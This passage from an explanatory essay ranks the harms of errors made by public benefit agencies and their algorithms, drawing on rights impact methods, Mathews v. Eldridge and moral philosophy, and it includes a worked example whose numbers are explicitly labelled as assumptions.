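Mantelero (2026) has since written such a method for researchers who apply for EU funding, and stresses in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* that it is not official EU guidance. The assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability and seriousness of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of repairing it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method produces no numerical score and does not average the ratings. A low risk to privacy therefore can't offset a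 very high risk of discrimination. But if an agency finds a high risk to two rights and can afford to reduce only one, the ratings don't show which one to reduce.

### Mathews v. Eldridge: is a safeguard worth its cost?

American courts have a test for how careful an agency must be before it takes something away from a person. It comes from Mathews v. Eldridge, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

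1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Judges do not put numbers on these factors, but the reasoning resembles a calculation. If a safeguard lowers the chance of a mistake from $r_0$ to $r_1$, a mistake does harm $H$, and the safeguard costs $K$ per case, it is worth having when

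$$(r_0 - r_1)\,H > K$$

Suppose phoning claimants before stopping their payments costs €30 per call and lowers the chance of a wrongful stop from 5% to 4%. The calls are worthwhile if a wrongful stop does more than €3,000 of harm. An agency can often tell whether the harm exceeds that figure without knowing the exact amount.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, partly because disability benefit, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and because he would receive back pay if he later won his case. The majority treated the harm as reversible because the money could be repaid, but Justice Brennan's dissent pointed to evidence that the family had lost its home and furniture, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

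The case also shows how hard it is to estimate the risk of a mistake. The two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants took to a late stage of appeal. The lower figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and the higher one is probably inflated because people with strong cases are more likely to persist.

### Bannister and Connolly: expert judgement

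Bannister and Connolly (2020), in *Administration by algorithm*, propose that experts judge a public sector algorithm by its type, its transparency, how easily people can understand it, and its impact. The type depends on whether the algorithm uses subjective data and whether it acts without human approval. An algorithm that does both is the riskiest.

For impact they sketch a six-step scale, with the four middle steps divided into short, medium and long term:

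| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Nudge | Public advice |
| Minor | The amount of a benefit |
| Moderate | An exam grade that costs a student a university place |
| Serious | A housing grant or free legal aid |
| Life-altering | A prison sentence, or taking a child into care |
| Dangerous | Who gets medical treatment |

An agency could use this scale to grade individual decisions as well as whole systems. But the steps classify decisions by subject, and a mistake in "the amount of a benefit" may be far from minor if the benefit is someone's only income. The scale also doesn't distinguish wrongly refusing a housing grant from wrongly paying one. Bannister and Connolly call the scale tentative. They think it would be easy to turn their four headings into a score, but prefer to leave the weighing to experts.

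An algorithm's opacity mainly makes its errors harder to notice and challenge, and so less likely to be corrected. It doesn't make the algorithm more harmful in itself, and an agency can estimate the chance of correction separately.

| Method | What it rates | Can it rank single errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | A whole system | No |
| HUDERIA | Each possible harm to each group | Yes, once the agency chooses how to combine the judgements |
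| EU AI Act assessment | An agency's use of a system | It lists the risks without ordering them |
| Mantelero's method | The risk to each right | Only roughly, by level |
| Mathews v. Eldridge | A procedure | It can compare errors that a safeguard would prevent, but without numbers |
| Bannister and Connolly | An algorithm | The impact scale can grade single decisions |

### A worked example

An imaginary benefits agency makes five kinds of error. Every number below is an assumption, chosen to show how a ranking works.

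One point is the harm of a needless document check, which causes some worry and takes an afternoon of looking for papers. A missed overpayment costs taxpayers €600 on average, which counts as six points at one point per €100. The points are averages over the people affected, so they already reflect how many of them have savings.

| Error | People a year | Points per month | Months if corrected | Months if not | Chance of correction | Lasting harm in points |
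|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless document check | 20,000 | 1 in total | – | – | – | 0 |
| Delayed first payment | 2,000 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| False fraud debt | 400 | 5 | 6 | 36 | 40% | 20 |
| Wrongly stopped disability benefit | 250 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 75% | 80 |
| Missed overpayment | 4,000 | 6 in total | – | – | 25% | 0 |

For the three errors that last for months, the expected harm is

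$$N\,\big[\,s\,\big(c\,d_1 + (1-c)\,d_2\big) + L\,\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $s$ the points per month, $c$ the chance of correction, $d_1$ and $d_2$ the months with and without correction, and $L$ the lasting harm. A false fraud debt lasts 24 months on average, because 40% of them last six months and 60% last 36. At 5 points a month that makes 120, and the lasting harm brings it to 140. For 400 people, the total is 56,000.

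Correcting a missed overpayment means the agency recovers the money. In the example, this counts as removing the harm, although repayment also hurts the claimant.

| Error | Points per person | Total | Total if points are halved | Total if points are doubled | Total if never corrected | Total if always corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fraud debt | 140 | 56,000 | 28,000 | 112,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
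| Wrongly stopped disability benefit | 200 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Delayed first payment | 12 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 48,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Needless document check | 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Missed overpayment | 4.5 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 24,000 | 0 |

Wrongly stopping a disability benefit does the most harm to the individual, but false debts do more harm in total because there are more of them. Needless checks do the least harm per person, but together they do more harm than missed overpayments.

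### Which positions hold

False debts and stopped disability benefits remain in the top two places if the agency halves or doubles the points for any one error. Their order can change, and so can the order of the other three. The agency can therefore be fairly confident about tackling these two errors first, even if it doesn't know which is worse.

A large enough mistake in the points would still change the ranking. If a needless check were three times as bad as assumed, checks would total 60,000 points and head the list. The top two could also swap places if the agency is wrong about both. If the points for a stopped benefit were halved and those for a delayed payment doubled, delays would do almost twice as much harm as stopped benefits.

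Changing the correction rate affects the two leading errors, false debts and stopped disability benefits, very differently. False debts rank first only because the agency corrects so few of them. They would lose first place if it corrected more than half, and they would fall below delayed payments if it corrected more than about 93%. If the agency corrected both leading errors at the same rate, stopped disability benefits would do at least as much harm as false debts, whatever that rate was.

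Stopped benefits stay in the top two no matter how many the agency corrects, because much of the damage occurs in the first four months or is permanent. Correcting cases sooner helps more than correcting more of them. If the agency still corrected only 75% of cases, but after one month instead of four, the total would fall to 38,750, slightly lower than if it corrected every case after four months. The agency might achieve most of this reduction by continuing to pay people while it investigates.

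### Adding up harms, or helping the worst off first

Adding up points implies that 200 needless checks are as bad as one wrongly stopped disability benefit. An agency that had to choose should then spare 20,000 people a needless check rather than prevent 99 wrongful stops, which many people would find hard to accept.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example of the same problem. A man is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the man however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the man's.

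One alternative is to give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, which Derek Parfit called the priority view. On this view, the same amount of suffering matters more if the person's life is worse to begin with. This weight would be in addition to the severity points, which already account for the loss of €500 hurting a poor person more.

Suppose that harm to people with no savings counts double, and that they make up 80% of those who wrongly lose disability benefit and 50% of those given false debts. If each error's harm is spread evenly among its victims, the weighted totals are 90,000 for stopped benefits and 84,000 for false debts, so stopped benefits move from second to first in the ranking.

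Under a stricter rule, the agency would always prevent the gravest individual harm first. It would put stopped disability benefits first even if there were only one case a year, and would spend nothing on preventing needless checks while that case remained. Alex Voorhoeve defends a position between these, in which many small harms can together outweigh a somewhat larger one but never a much graver one. On this view, enough false debts could outweigh a stopped benefit, but no number of needless checks could. It is hard to say where the dividing line falls, because any line will separate two harms that are almost equally bad.

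The agency should also find out whether the harms it counts as small lead to larger ones. If one in 500 people checked misses the letter asking for documents and wrongly loses disability benefit as a result, 20,000 needless checks cause 40 wrongful stops, worth 8,000 points.

### Are the harms comparable?

A false fraud debt damages someone's good name, while a stopped disability benefit may leave a person unable to wash. Some philosophers argue that no common scale exists for such different harms. Their test is to ask someone who can't say which of the two is worse to imagine that the benefit stopped for one day longer. If the harms had been exactly equal, the extra day would make the stopped benefit worse. Most people still couldn't say which was worse, which suggests that the harms were never equal.

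This is a good reason to distrust an exact order at the top of the list, but the agency can still rank errors. It can treat both errors as urgent and leave them unordered. Other comparisons hardly need a common scale. Wrongly stopping a disability benefit is worse for the person affected than delaying a first payment, whatever the exact scores, because it does more harm each month, lasts longer even when the agency corrects it, and leaves lasting damage.

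Health researchers face the same objection when they compare blindness with depression. For the Global Burden of Disease project, they asked more than 30,000 people in several countries which of two described people was healthier, and used the answers to weight each condition by severity. A benefits agency could ask claimants similar questions about its errors to learn how they weigh the harms, though a majority can undervalue a harm that few of its members have experienced.

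### Do rights set limits?

Another objection is that some treatment is wrong however much good it does. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over the general welfare. On this view, an agency may not accuse people in secret or select them by ethnicity, even if doing so would lower the total points.

An agency can accept this and still rank errors by first ruling out whatever violates a right, then comparing the harms that remain. HUDERIA allows this order, because an agency can reject a system as incompatible with human rights before assessing it further.

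But rights can't replace the ranking, because every procedure will sometimes produce a wrong result. If people had an absolute right never to face a false accusation, the state could not investigate anyone. It makes more sense to say that they have a right to a fair procedure, including the chance to know the evidence and answer it. How much the agency must spend on making that procedure more accurate again depends on costs and harms, as it did in Eldridge's case.

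### Are the numbers too precise?

A total of 56,000 points is based on guesses, even though it looks like a measurement. An official could adjust the guesses until the ranking matched the budget, and few outsiders would notice.

Rating errors in words instead of numbers doesn't solve this. Suppose an agency calls a harm "serious" if it is worth 10 points or more, and "likely" if its chance is at least 10%. An error with an 11% chance of causing 11 points of harm is serious and likely. One with a 9% chance of causing 200 points is serious but unlikely, so it ranks lower, although its expected harm is about 15 times as great. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that grids that combine such categories can rank risks in the wrong order.

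Setting a threshold ranks errors, even if the agency never puts numbers on the harms. Working the cost rule backwards from a threshold gives the ratio of harms it implies. If the imaginary agency imposes a fraud debt whenever it is 60% sure, it is treating a false debt as one and a half times as bad as a missed overpayment (60% divided by 40%). In the table, a false debt is about 31 times as bad, which would require the agency to be 97% sure. Halving the points for a false debt would lower that only to 94%. The estimates are rough, but good enough to show that 60% is too low.

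Even if nobody chose 60%, and staff just worked through as many cases as they had time for, the agency has still ranked the errors by accident, and the consequences for claimants are the same. An agency with a threshold has therefore already taken a position, which it could write down and defend. This doesn't prove that adding up points is the right way to rank errors.

### What if nobody recorded the harm?

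The most practical objection is that agencies rarely know how much harm their errors do. Errors that nobody corrects aren't recorded as errors. When one is corrected, the database may show that an official cancelled a debt, but not that the claimant had sold her car to pay it.

Missing records can distort a ranking badly. The imaginary agency would know about only the 160 of its 400 false debts that it corrected. Each lasted six months and did 50 points of harm, so the recorded total would be 8,000 points instead of 56,000. The agency does record every check that found nothing, and these add up to 20,000 points. From its own files, it would conclude that needless checks do more harm than false fraud accusations.

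An agency can cheaply fill some of the gaps in what it knows about the harm its errors do. Its files already contain the dates when payments stopped and resumed, and it could interview people who won their appeals about what happened in the meantime. To find uncorrected errors, it could ask independent staff to re-examine a random sample of final decisions.

Suppose the agency imposes 2,000 fraud debts a year, and a recheck of 100 finds that 20 are false. Allowing for chance, the true number of false debts is probably between about 240 and 560. At 140 points each, they do between 34,000 and 78,000 points of harm. Rechecking 100 files would therefore be enough to show that false debts do more harm than delayed payments, but not whether they do more harm than stopped disability benefits.
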